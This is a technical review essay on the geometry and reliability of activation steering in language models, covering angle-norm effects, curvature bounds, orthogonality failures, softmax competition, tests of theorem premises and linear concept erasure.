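Even if a concept has a straight direction v, its strength could be the dot product h·v, which grows with the length of the activation h, or the cosine between h and v, which does not. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva) compares the two in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained linear classifiers on the raw activations, the activations scaled to length 1, and the lengths alone. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a set of film reviews, the accuracies were 88.5%, 88.4% and 47.9%, respectively. The pattern was the same across the other models and datasets, even in Gemma, where lengths typically varied by 53% of their average, compared with 6% to 9% in the other models.

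If a concept's strength is an angle, adding αv does not change it in proportion to α. Take an activation of length r with no component along v, where v has length 1. To give it a cosine of γ with v, one must add

α = rγ/√(1 − γ²).

Reaching a cosine of 0.5 requires an edit of 0.58r, 0.7 requires 0.98r, and 0.9 requires 2.06r. The same α also rotates a short activation further than a long one, so a fixed steering strength has different effects on different tokens.

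The length of the steered activations still affected text quality. When Aparin and Gaintseva held the cosine at 0.7 and made the steered activations 1.2 times their original length, perplexity was about 1.8 times lower than at the original length, while scores on the target concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a longer activation can carry more of the other information. However, the model rescales activations before each later computation, which cancels a common factor like 1.2, so the benefit must arise in the residual stream itself.

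Preserving an activation's length did not guarantee fluent text. Two of the tested methods kept the length fixed. One added a vector and rescaled the result, while the other rotated every activation by the same angle. At high strength, the second had much higher perplexity than the first. Even a correct proof that an edit preserves length is therefore weak evidence that the edit is safe.

### Normalisation mixes separate coordinates

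A transformer layer's two main computations are attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network that processes each token separately. The equations in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) use the usual arrangement, in which the model normalises (rescales) the activation before each computation.

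An activation of (3, 4), with one concept on each axis, has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Steering the first concept by adding 3 changes the activation to (6, 4). The second coordinate is still 4, as the decomposition argument guarantees, but the length is now about 7.21, so normalisation gives (0.83, 0.55). Steering added only to the first coordinate, but the next computation receives a second coordinate that is 31% smaller.

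The effect is small for weak edits. If v is orthogonal to h, normalisation multiplies everything outside v by

1/√(1 + (α/‖h‖)²).

Normalisation shrinks the rest of the activation by 0.5% when the edit is a tenth of the activation's length, and by 29% when the two are equally long. As α grows, the normalised activation approaches v for any prompt.

The gradient of the normalised second coordinate, g, shows why orthogonal concept directions don't help. At the point (3, 4), the gradient, which gives the slope of g along each axis, is (−0.096, 0.072). Steering along v = (1, 0) therefore starts to lower g by 0.096 per unit. Although v is orthogonal to the other concept's direction, its cosine with the gradient is −0.8, and it would have to be orthogonal to the gradient for even a very small edit to leave g unchanged.

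Normalisation at least shrinks all the untouched coordinates by the same factor, whereas an MLP can combine coordinates. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are features with orthogonal directions. If b is 1, raising a from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 and changes everything that depends on it.

### A guarantee with a curvature term

A more realistic guarantee would allow for these effects and limit their size. Let g(h) be a smooth measure of an off-target behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and let v have length 1. During the edit, g depends on a single number t, which runs from 0 to α:

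φ(t) = g(h + tv).

The slope at the start is φ′(0) = ∇g(h)·v, the overlap between the gradient and the steering vector. Suppose that the curvature |φ″(t)| is at most M along the whole path. Then the slope at t differs from the starting slope by at most Mt, and integrating from 0 to α gives

|g(h + αv) − g(h)| ≤ α|∇g(h)·v| + ½Mα².

This is Taylor's theorem with a bound on the remainder. The usual guarantee of no change is the special case where v is orthogonal to the gradient and M is zero.

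Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the gradient has length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.02 with v, and that M = 0.02 and α = 8. The overlap is 0.01, so the first term is 0.08. The second, the curvature term, is ½ × 0.02 × 64 = 0.64. Making v orthogonal to the gradient would lower the bound only from 0.72 to 0.64, while halving α would lower it to 0.20. With these values of the overlap and M, the curvature term is larger than the first whenever α is above 1.

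M has to bound the curvature along the whole path. In the normalisation example, the curvature is 0.0026 at the start but reaches 0.0126 along the way, so measuring it only at the unsteered activation would underestimate M by a factor of about five. With the correct M, the bound is 0.34, and the actual change is 0.25.

A rough estimate of the curvature needs only three runs of the model: one unsteered, one at strength α and one at 2α. If e(α) is the change in g at strength α and the curvature is roughly constant, then

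curvature ≈ (e(2α) − 2e(α))/α².

If the true changes in the invented example equalled their bounds (0.20 at strength 4 and 0.72 at strength 8), the formula would give (0.72 − 0.40)/16 = 0.02. This is only an estimate of M, because the curvature could be greater somewhere between the measured points. The measure g also has to be smooth. Log-probabilities usually are, but a judge's verdict on a finished text can jump after a tiny edit.

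### The steering Hessian

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) measures curvature in real models using the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is the negative log-probability of one word at the start of the reply, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. This loss measures the target behaviour, so the results give no value of M for off-target behaviour.

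They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviours (sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal) and three layers per model and behaviour, for 36 combinations in total. For each, they used 12 prompts to estimate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix. The ratio between the two ranged from 50 to 3,727. The exact ratios are uncertain. For refusal in the Qwen model, using 80 iterations in the estimate instead of 20 increased the ratio from 766 to 1,488. But curvature clearly depends on direction. A bound based on the worst case over all directions could be far too pessimistic, so a useful bound needs the curvature along the steering vector itself.

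Azizi and colleagues then took the difference of means and removed its component along the 15 directions of greatest curvature. This component had 1% to 5% of the squared length, or 10% to 22% of the length. In all 25 comparisons on open-ended text, the cleaned vector did better than the original. The contrast was greatest for refusal, where the original vector often had the opposite of the intended effect:

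| Model | Harmful requests refused: unsteered | Original vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

They also checked an off-target behaviour: how often the models refused harmless questions that sound dangerous. Qwen's refusal rate was 4% without steering, 16% with the original vector and 11% with the cleaned one. Llama's was 11% to 12% in all three cases.

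These results are good evidence that a small part of a steering vector can do a lot of harm. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the high-curvature directions reverse the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations. Azizi and colleagues count an input as reversed if the unwanted word is more probable than the wanted one after steering, even if it was already more probable and steering changed nothing. Reversal rates for the high-curvature directions ranged from 53% to 100%, but random directions also scored 60% to 86% in most conditions.

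Their theory bounds how much the cleaning step changes the target loss, using a gradient term and a curvature term as in the bound above. Cleaning does not guarantee the other result they claim, which is that the vector's curvature falls by a factor of at least the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth largest. That ratio had a median of 4. Suppose the curvature is 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and the vector has 5% of its squared length on the first axis. Its curvature is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15. Removing the first component lowers this to 1, a reduction of 13%. The reduction in their models may be larger, but only measuring it for each vector could establish that.

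### Whether orthogonal edits stay separate

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that orthogonal directions could still influence each other in later layers.

In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) tests whether orthogonalised edits survive as they pass through a model. The edits push a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model towards empathy, accountability and minimalism, whose vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87. In layers 9 to 20, Deng makes the vectors orthogonal and mixes them into the attention output with strengths of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, keeping the length of that output fixed. In layers 22 to 30, which are not edited, Deng measures how far the activation has moved along three orthogonal directions computed from the same vectors.

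| Layer and method | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, orthogonalised | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Layer 22, not orthogonalised | 1.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Layer 30, orthogonalised | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Layer 30, not orthogonalised | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

All three components are still present at layer 30, which Deng takes as evidence that the signals remain separable. But their proportions have drifted from the 3 : 2 : 1 ratio of the strengths to 2.4 : 1.4 : 1 at layer 22 and about 1.7 : 1 : 1 at layer 30. Orthogonalising mainly halved the first component and had little effect on the third.

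We would also expect some of an added vector to survive, because the residual stream carries it forward unless later layers cancel it. Since Deng applied all three edits at once, the third component could come partly from the first edit. Applying one edit at a time and measuring movement along the other two directions would test for this.

Deng's experiment with 50 school mathematics problems is more informative about guarantees. An instruction-tuned version of the model solved 92% of them without steering, 98% with the full method, and 92% with the method minus orthogonalisation. When Deng kept the orthogonalisation and the fixed length but applied the edit to the output of the whole layer, accuracy fell to 4%, the same as with plain addition. The edits were orthogonal and preserved length in both the 98% run and the 4% run, so nobody could have predicted from a proof of those two properties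 which run would fail.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried orthogonalisation on two behaviours that are easy to confuse. *Yielding* means abandoning a correct answer because the user objects without giving evidence. *Updating* means correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. A developer would want less yielding and more updating, but training against yielding can also reduce updating. In one case, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure reduced yielding by 32.9 percentage points and updating by about 50.

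The steering directions for the two behaviours had cosines between 0.40 and 0.84 across four models and four datasets. Ma and colleagues removed each vector's component along the other, then steered the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They called a setting selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved both with evidence given as a reference note and with evidence given as the user's own claim.

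| Model | Selective settings before (of 9) | After orthogonalisation (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 1 |

The number of settings with selective control doubled from 5 to 10 of 36, which is encouraging, but exact orthogonality did not produce it in the other 26. If the three changes were independent coin tosses, about 4.5 settings would qualify by chance, or about 9 if the two updating scores always moved together. The setting that Ma and colleagues single out as Gemma's best used the original, non-orthogonalised vectors. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it doesn't identify the cause of the failures. Later layers may mix the two directions, or the directions may be poor estimates of whatever drives the behaviours.

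### Competition through the softmax

Even if an edit reaches the final logits without any mixing, it can change the probability of a word whose logit stays the same, because the softmax makes all probabilities add up to 1. For example, three words with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the third logit to 2 changes these to about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, so the second word loses more than a third of its probability although its logit is still 1.

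The odds between the first two words, however, are still about 2.7 to 1. The theorem by Park and colleagues about "King" and "king" concerns odds of this kind, so it does not cover the probability of either word alone. A reviewer should check whether a proposition about unchanged output refers to logits, odds or probabilities.

For a small edit, the rate of change of a word's probability p is

p × (the rise in its logit − the average rise),

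where the average weights each word by its current probability. A word can lose probability even though its logit goes up, if its competitors' logits go up faster. The average also shifts as steering changes the probabilities, so some words become more likely at first and less likely later.

How much an edit changes a probability also depends on the starting probability. Suppose a word's log-odds start at −4 and steering adds 1 for each unit of strength. The word's probability is then 2% at strength 0, 12% at strength 2, 50% at strength 4 and 88% at strength 6. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports S-shaped curves like this one for depression, joy and evil in model outputs. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) measures the distance between final activations by how much their output distributions differ, and reports better control and stability than with ordinary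 straight-line geometry.

### Small edits and average effects

Linearity can still be a good approximation in some cases. Wurgaft and colleagues cite work by Bigelow and others in which a concept's log-probability rose linearly with steering strength, as expected if the concept has a straight direction. A smooth function is also close to linear over a short enough distance, so the practical question is how far an edit can go before the approximation becomes poor.

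In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) tested the linearity assumption in models similar to GPT-2. If the response is linear, the effect of two edits together should equal the sum of their separate effects. They found that this approximately holds within a limited range, where gradients also predict the effects of edits at different layers and tokens. Outside that range, the difference between the combined effect and the sum shows how far the approximation has failed.

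Skifstad and colleagues provide the strongest practical case for linearity. They approximate each layer by its Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives, computed at an average activation. Jacobians at different activations in the same layer were strongly correlated, so one matrix per layer can be used for many prompts. They use these matrices to predict how an edit will affect later layers, and choose the edit at each layer based on those predictions. Their method controlled toxicity, truthfulness and refusal better than existing ones.

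However, a layer can be perfectly linear and still mix concepts. The matrix

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

sends the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. If a later readout uses the direction w, an edit v before this layer changes it by αw·(Av). The condition for no change is therefore w·(Av) = 0, which is generally different from w·v = 0. Good local linearity makes this condition easy to check, because the Jacobian supplies A. It does not justify the ordinary orthogonality assumption.

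Many useful edits are also large. An edit that gives an activation a cosine of 0.7 with the steering vector can be about as long as the activation itself. Azizi and colleagues estimated curvature at a strength of 1 but generated text at strengths of 3 and 5, and acknowledge that their bounds do not cover the stronger edits. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the cross-entropy (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) is U-shaped around zero strength, as one would expect if curvature caused most of the damage.

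Steering often works on average even when it is unreliable for single prompts. A difference of means is an average, so it can capture a tendency that many prompts share. Yet Azizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering with it moved behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. Averages can also hide off-target effects. If an edit raises the probability of a correct answer by 10 percentage points on half the prompts and lowers it by 10 on the other half, the average change is zero even though the edit affects every prompt.

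## Telling a test of the assumptions from a test of the method

A steering method can work well even when its theorem doesn't explain why. Ogasawara and colleagues tested their methods on Llama 3.1 8B with benchmarks for social bias, toxicity and truthfulness. Giving the three traits separate coordinates raised the scores from 59.5, 89.0 and 63.0 to 69.5, 95.0 and 78.5. The same method without the separation scored higher, at 72.0, 96.0 and 84.0, so the gains are not good evidence for the theorem about separate coordinates. Plain addition lowered all three scores, so the gains again seem to come from setting each trait to a target.

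### Three kinds of test

A *premise test* measures something the theorem assumes, such as the cosine between two concept directions. A *prediction test* measures the quantity in the theorem's conclusion, such as the change in one trait when an engineer steers another. A *performance test* measures how well the method works, for example by counting how many harmful requests the steered model refuses.

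A theorem has the form "if A, then B". If B is false, at least one premise in A is false, but A can be false even when B is true, because B can have other causes. A successful prediction supports the premises more when it would have been unlikely without them. Many edits could make a score go up, so a correctly predicted rise is weak evidence for the premises. A formula for the size of the rise, like the variance formula for robot control, would be much harder to match by luck. Performance tests usually support the premises least, since the benchmark score often doesn't appear in the theorem.

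### Varying a premise from true to false

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) ran an experiment that others could copy. Their method removes a concept such as gender from a model's activations, or changes the concept's value, while trying to keep everything else. An encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the concept's value c. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises statistical dependence between z and c. To steer, they run the decoder with a different value c′.

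Their theory assumes that each activation x equals f(u, c), where u is the rest of the content. It also assumes that u and c are independent and that different pairs (u, c) always give different activations. If reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, then z keeps all the information in u. With one more condition on u, steering is exact, meaning that the decoder returns f(u, c′), the activation that the same content would have had with the new value c′.

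Nobody knows the true u for a real activation, so Simai and colleagues built a simulation in which they did. The content was three random numbers and the concept had four possible values. A parameter ran from 0, where concept and content were independent, to 1, where the first number determined the concept. They trained a new encoder and decoder at each of nine settings, five of which appear here:

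| Dependence between concept and content | Steered activations that a classifier assigns to the target value | Squared distance from the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.056 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0.118 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.206 |

Steering papers usually report performance tests like the classifier's verdict, which stays perfect even when the independence premise is completely false. The distance from f(u, c′), a prediction test, grows almost nineteenfold in that case but remains far below the distance of about 1.53 without steering.

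Erasure followed the same pattern. A classifier that tried to recover the concept from z did no better than chance at any setting. The damage appeared only when Simai and colleagues tried to recover the content. The code lost more and more information about the first number, while the other two remained almost fully recoverable. They reasonably conclude that the method tolerates moderate dependence. But anyone who had looked only at the two classifiers could not have known whether the premise was true.

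The simulation also breaks the extra condition on u, apparently by accident. Exact steering requires that no rearrangement of u leaves its distribution unchanged, but Simai and colleagues drew u from a normal distribution centred on zero, which stays the same when u is replaced with −u. An encoder could therefore store u for one concept value and −u for another. Reconstruction would be perfect and z would be independent of c, yet steering would return the wrong content. The error at zero dependence was only 0.011, so this clearly didn't happen. Something outside the theorem must have prevented it, perhaps a tendency of training to find simple encoders.

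They also tested premises on real data, in an experiment on toxic text with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sorted the prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicted toxicity 71.4% of the time, against 50% by chance, so concept and content were not independent. Reconstruction was also far from perfect. Replacing each activation with its steered version raised perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807, and passing activations through the encoder and decoder without steering had a similar effect.

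To generate text, they therefore kept the original activation and added only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two concept values. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.81. Because they also checked the theorem's premises, we know that the method performed well on data that violated two of them.

### A measurement for each premise

Steering theorems tend to share a small number of premises, and each has a measurement that could refute it.

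| Premise | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour has a single direction | Cosines between the steering vector and the activation differences of new prompt pairs | Cosines near zero, or groups of pairs that point in different directions |
| Concepts are orthogonal | Cosines between the steering vector and each protected concept | Cosines clearly larger than those of random directions |
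| The two classes are separable | Overlap between the classes along the proposed direction, on new prompts | About as much overlap as with shuffled labels |
| Concept and content are independent | Accuracy of a classifier that predicts the concept from topic, length or other content | Accuracy above chance |
| The readout is exact | Readout error on new activations, including steered ones | Any error beyond measurement noise; an error as large as the spread of the predictions may also reverse the conclusion |

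Testing on new prompts matters because a steering vector fits the prompts it came from. Even when 250 differences of equal length point in random directions, each has a cosine of about 1/√250, or 0.06, with their average. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector show how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. Testing several strengths, including negative ones, can reveal a response that levels off or reverses. Measuring off-target behaviours is the only way to tell whether the edit is selective.

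### Whether a behaviour has a single direction

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the single-direction and separability premises in Llama 2 7B, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about different behaviours. For each dataset, they computed the difference of means from 250 pairs and steered the model on 500 other prompts. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering was stronger and more reliable where the differences for individual pairs pointed in a similar direction to the steering vector, and where the two classes overlapped less along it.

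They also made seven versions of each vector by adding instructions, worked examples or the final answer to the prompts. No version was clearly best, yet the cosine similarities between versions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If each behaviour had one direction and a vector worked only by matching it, the seven versions should have pointed in nearly the same direction. Reading activations at different tokens may explain part of the difference, but similarities fell as low as 0.25 even among versions that all included the answer. Equal performance is therefore poor evidence that two vectors represent the same thing.

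A measurement in the first author's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), shows how far these behaviours are from having one shared difference. Braun divided the length of each individual difference by the length of the steering vector. The typical ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. The projections of the individual differences onto the steering vector average exactly the vector's length, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to a typical cosine of about 1/2, or an angle of 60 degrees, and a ratio of 4 corresponds to about 76 degrees.

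These angles do not rule out a common direction, since each difference could be a shared vector plus details of the prompt that have no effect on the behaviour. Testing this would require steering with what remains after the shared vector is removed and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Braun also cautions that the findings are correlations and do not prove that disagreement among the differences causes unreliable steering.

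Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋),

where μ is the difference of means and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the two classes. They computed it on half of each dataset and measured steering on the other half. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. It was still 0.74 after they removed differences between datasets, or between layers.

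Some of this correlation may come from the size of the edit. Bhattarai and Alhanai defined steerability as the change in logits per unit of strength and did not scale the vectors to equal length, so a longer μ meant a larger edit as well as a higher SNR. But on the personality datasets, they found that the SNR predicted steerability better than ‖μ‖² alone in five of the six models. Repeating the main experiment with edits of equal length would show how much of the correlation remains. Edit size has less effect on the share of prompts that move the wrong way, which Braun and colleagues report, because doubling a small edit rarely changes the sign of its effect.

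To explain why the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) predicts steerability, they simulated activations as sums of known, overlapping features. SNR correlated at 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered the true direction, and at −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. They take this as evidence that steering depends on recovering the right direction and not on how orthogonal the features are.

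The 0.91 mostly follows from arithmetic. In the simulation, the classes differ on average only along the true direction, so the error in μ is sampling error, with an expected squared length of (V₊ + V₋)/n for n pairs. The squared cosine between μ and the true direction is then roughly

1 − 1/(n × SNR).

With 400 pairs and an SNR of 0.01, the cosine is about 0.87, however much the features overlap. Real classes can also differ systematically in topic or length, and a vector that encodes length can have a very high SNR. A high SNR therefore shows that there are enough data to estimate the difference of means, but not that the difference represents the behaviour. The simulation also does not measure interference, since it tracks only one direction and involves no steering.

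### Controls at frozen settings

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used all the controls described above on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours. Raj used validation data to choose a layer and strength for each behaviour, allowing accuracy on three general benchmarks to fall by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested these choices, unchanged, on new questions. The 109 distinct settings moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, almost exactly as much as on the validation data.

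The three kinds of control vector were random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. Each kind had an average effect close to zero. This is strong evidence that the learned direction matters and that the real vector's effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model. As Raj notes, it doesn't establish that the direction is unique, and Braun and colleagues' seven different vectors suggest that it often isn't.

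Other behaviour was harder to protect. Of the 24 settings chosen under the 1-point limit, only 9 passed the new tests of both behaviour and general accuracy. Under the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed. The 3-point settings also worsened performance outside the three benchmarks used to choose them. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points. With only 64 GSM8K questions, the drop in accuracy was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases.

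A language model rated sycophancy in free-text answers from 0 to 4. The average was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination, however, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, an effect that did not appear in the multiple-choice results. The hallucination result is based on 24 prompts per model, but it counts against the assumption that more steering always means more of the behaviour.

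Raj's most useful result for the orthogonality premise comes from steering one behaviour and measuring another. The 1,176 measurements covered all ordered pairs of behaviours, four models and seven depths, and each used an edit about a fifth as long as a typical activation. The cosine between two steering vectors had a correlation of 0.29 with the effect of one on the other's behaviour. The correlation between the absolute values of the cosine and the effect was only 0.04.

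The unsigned figure is the relevant one, because a guarantee based on orthogonality depends on small cosines producing small effects. Most of the effects were small, with averages at each depth between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, a table of small cosines can't replace measuring the other behaviours.

### Assumptions too loose to fail

A test of a premise is useless if a false premise would also pass it. Braun also projected activations onto directions learned by linear classifiers and found that the two classes separated completely, even for behaviours that are hard to steer. But the classifiers had learned those directions from the same 1,000 activations, which have 4,096 dimensions. Barring exact coincidences among the points, a flat boundary can separate 1,000 points in that many dimensions however they are labelled, even at random.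 The separation therefore needs to be measured on new prompts.

The same danger arises in causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network carries out a given algorithm. A researcher looks for an invertible map from activations to new coordinates, one of which represents a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then copies that coordinate's value from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Sutter and others that makes this test uninformative if the map can be any invertible function. Such maps can match every network to every algorithm, because they are flexible enough to perform the computation that the test attributes to the network.

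The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues prove that these can also produce false positives. Their example is a nonsense rule, that a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman and has no effect on the verb. The second, p, makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive, and is −2 for both sentences. Now define the coordinates

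y₁ = g and y₂ = p − 2g.

The man's sentence has coordinates (−1, 0) and the woman's has (1, −4). Copying y₁ from the woman's sentence to the man's gives (1, 0), which translates back to g = 1 and p = 2, so the verb becomes plural. Gender seems to control the verb only because the map has connected two unrelated directions. The theorem gives conditions under which such a map exists. Roughly, one direction must separate the inputs clearly, another must control the output, and the spread within each group must be small enough.

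Sutter and colleagues found such a "parasite feature" in Pythia 1B for the gender rule. They found another when testing a plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B stores a variable for carrying the one when it adds numbers such as 27 and 64. If it does, copying the value "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, they found a pair of dimensions in layer 20 that had this effect. Yet when they deleted both dimensions, the model still solved 98.8% of the additions, compared with 99.1% both normally and after deleting random pairs. They acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use those dimensions.

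They also examined ordinary agreement between subject and verb, which the model does compute. In this case, each input already lay in the region for its own output, and the direction that separated the inputs was not orthogonal to the direction that changed the verb. In the two false cases, the corresponding directions were orthogonal.

A successful steering edit can likewise combine a direction that detects a concept with an unrelated one that changes the output. Researchers who claim that a direction is the model's own variable should therefore test deleting it as well as steering along it. They should also run the whole procedure on a claim known to be false, such as the gender rule, and report how often that claim passes.

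### The guarantees examined so far

The table applies these distinctions to guarantees from the earlier sections. The coverage measurement by Sheng and colleagues comes closest to directly testing a premise on new prompts, while Miller and colleagues deliberately varied their premise.

| Paper | Premise that matters | Evidence on the premise | What else the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
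| Im and Li | A vector with a lower loss L steers better | Indirect: the vector with the lowest L won all 7 multiple-choice comparisons and 4 of 7 open-ended ones | Harm to answers that the model already favoured |
| Bodin and colleagues | The boundary between classes is perpendicular to a principal axis | An argument that the assumption is mild | Whether filtering shifts the mean within each group, for a separate proposition; it did |
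| Jeong and colleagues | An exact probe reads the same features that set the action probabilities | True by construction in the simulation; not true by design in the trained robot model | A steady rise in the chosen quantity in 138 of 140 cases, steering along a gradient |
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Later layers read each trait from its own coordinate | Indirect: the coordination score still varied with the power setting, about half as much as under plain addition | Effect of steering order; range of each trait; three benchmarks |
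| Sheng and colleagues | New harmless prompts stay within the directions of the sample | Direct: 95.9% to 99.3% of the squared length did, across layers in Llama | Refusal of attacks; answers to harmless questions; mathematics |
| Vu and Nguyen | Other features are orthogonal to the steering plane | An appeal to the near-orthogonality of features in general | Benchmark accuracy at each angle; refusal with a random plane |
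| Miller and colleagues | Less overlap between features means less interference | Direct: they varied the overlap with a penalty, and interference did not fall consistently | Success of name and animal swaps; accuracy on word problems |

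## Steering theorems that say more than their assumptions

A theorem with unrealistic premises can still be useful if its conclusion is surprising, quantitative or testable. For example, the coherence bound of Miller and colleagues assumes an idealised model but links interference to a quantity that anyone with the dictionary can measure. The results below use premises at least as idealised, but most predict something an experiment could contradict. Negative theorems, about what steering cannot do or reveal, can be just as trivial as positive ones, so they need the same scrutiny.

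### Equal means and linear erasure

Projecting a direction out of an activation is supposed to remove a concept, but a later layer might still be able to read the concept from what remains. *LEACE* (2023), a method for erasing concepts, comes with an exact answer for linear predictors. Let X be an activation and Z its class, such as male or female. A linear predictor computes b + WX, and a loss function L scores the prediction. The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

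- every class has the same mean activation;
- for every convex loss, no linear predictor does better on average than the best constant, which ignores X.

The first condition implies the second by Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within class z,

E[L(b + WX, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + W E[X | Z = z], z).

If every class has the same mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss from always predicting b + Wμ. So every linear predictor has a loss at least as high as that of some constant prediction.

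The converse is more surprising. Suppose only that the best constant is unbeatable under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. That constant predicts each class i with its overall frequency pᵢ. Since no change to the weights helps, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights for class i must be zero:

E[(pᵢ − 1{Z = i})X] = pᵢ(E[X] − E[X | Z = i]) = 0,

where 1{Z = i} is 1 for members of class i and 0 otherwise. So each class mean equals the overall mean. Failure under one loss forces the means to be equal, and equal means then guarantee failure under every other convex loss. A reader who accepted the premise about cross-entropy would hardly have guessed that.

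With two classes, an edit that replaces x with Px + b equalises the means exactly when Pm = 0, where m is the difference of means. Many matrices P satisfy this. *LEACE* finds the one with the smallest average squared change. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, μ is their mean and Σ is invertible, its edit is

r(x) = x − [m·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / m·Σ⁻¹m] m.

When Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], μ = 0 and m = (1, 0), ordinary projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), with an average squared change of 1. The edit above turns it into (0.8x₂, x₂), with an average squared change of 0.36. The change is smaller because the edit keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts. Keeping that part is safe because the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes.

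Earlier work assumed that the best eraser would be an orthogonal projection, since that finds the nearest point in a given subspace. Choosing a different subspace improves on this. The same edit is optimal for every inner product used to measure the change, whereas in *CANS* and *FishBack* the best edit depends on the matrix that defines the cost function.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors. If the activation is always 0 in one class and equally likely to be −1 or 1 in the other, both classes have mean 0, but the activation's absolute value identifies the class every time. The eraser also equalizes the class means only on the data used to fit it.

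### Leakage within groups

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a limit that applies even to linear predictors. Suppose a hospital shares embeddings (a model's activations for its chest X-rays) so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. In the paper's data, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

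A diagnostic score that averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for all others, with or without a tube, would average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. After linear erasure, every linear score must have the same average for both groups, so none can behave this way. Any linear score that still detects collapsed lungs must also depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage.

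The proof is little more than the averaging in this example, but the result isn't trivial in the way the decomposition argument is. It contradicts what many users of an eraser would expect, and its premises are measurable. The hospital can check whether diagnosis and treatment are associated and whether the embeddings still contain a linear signal for the diagnosis.

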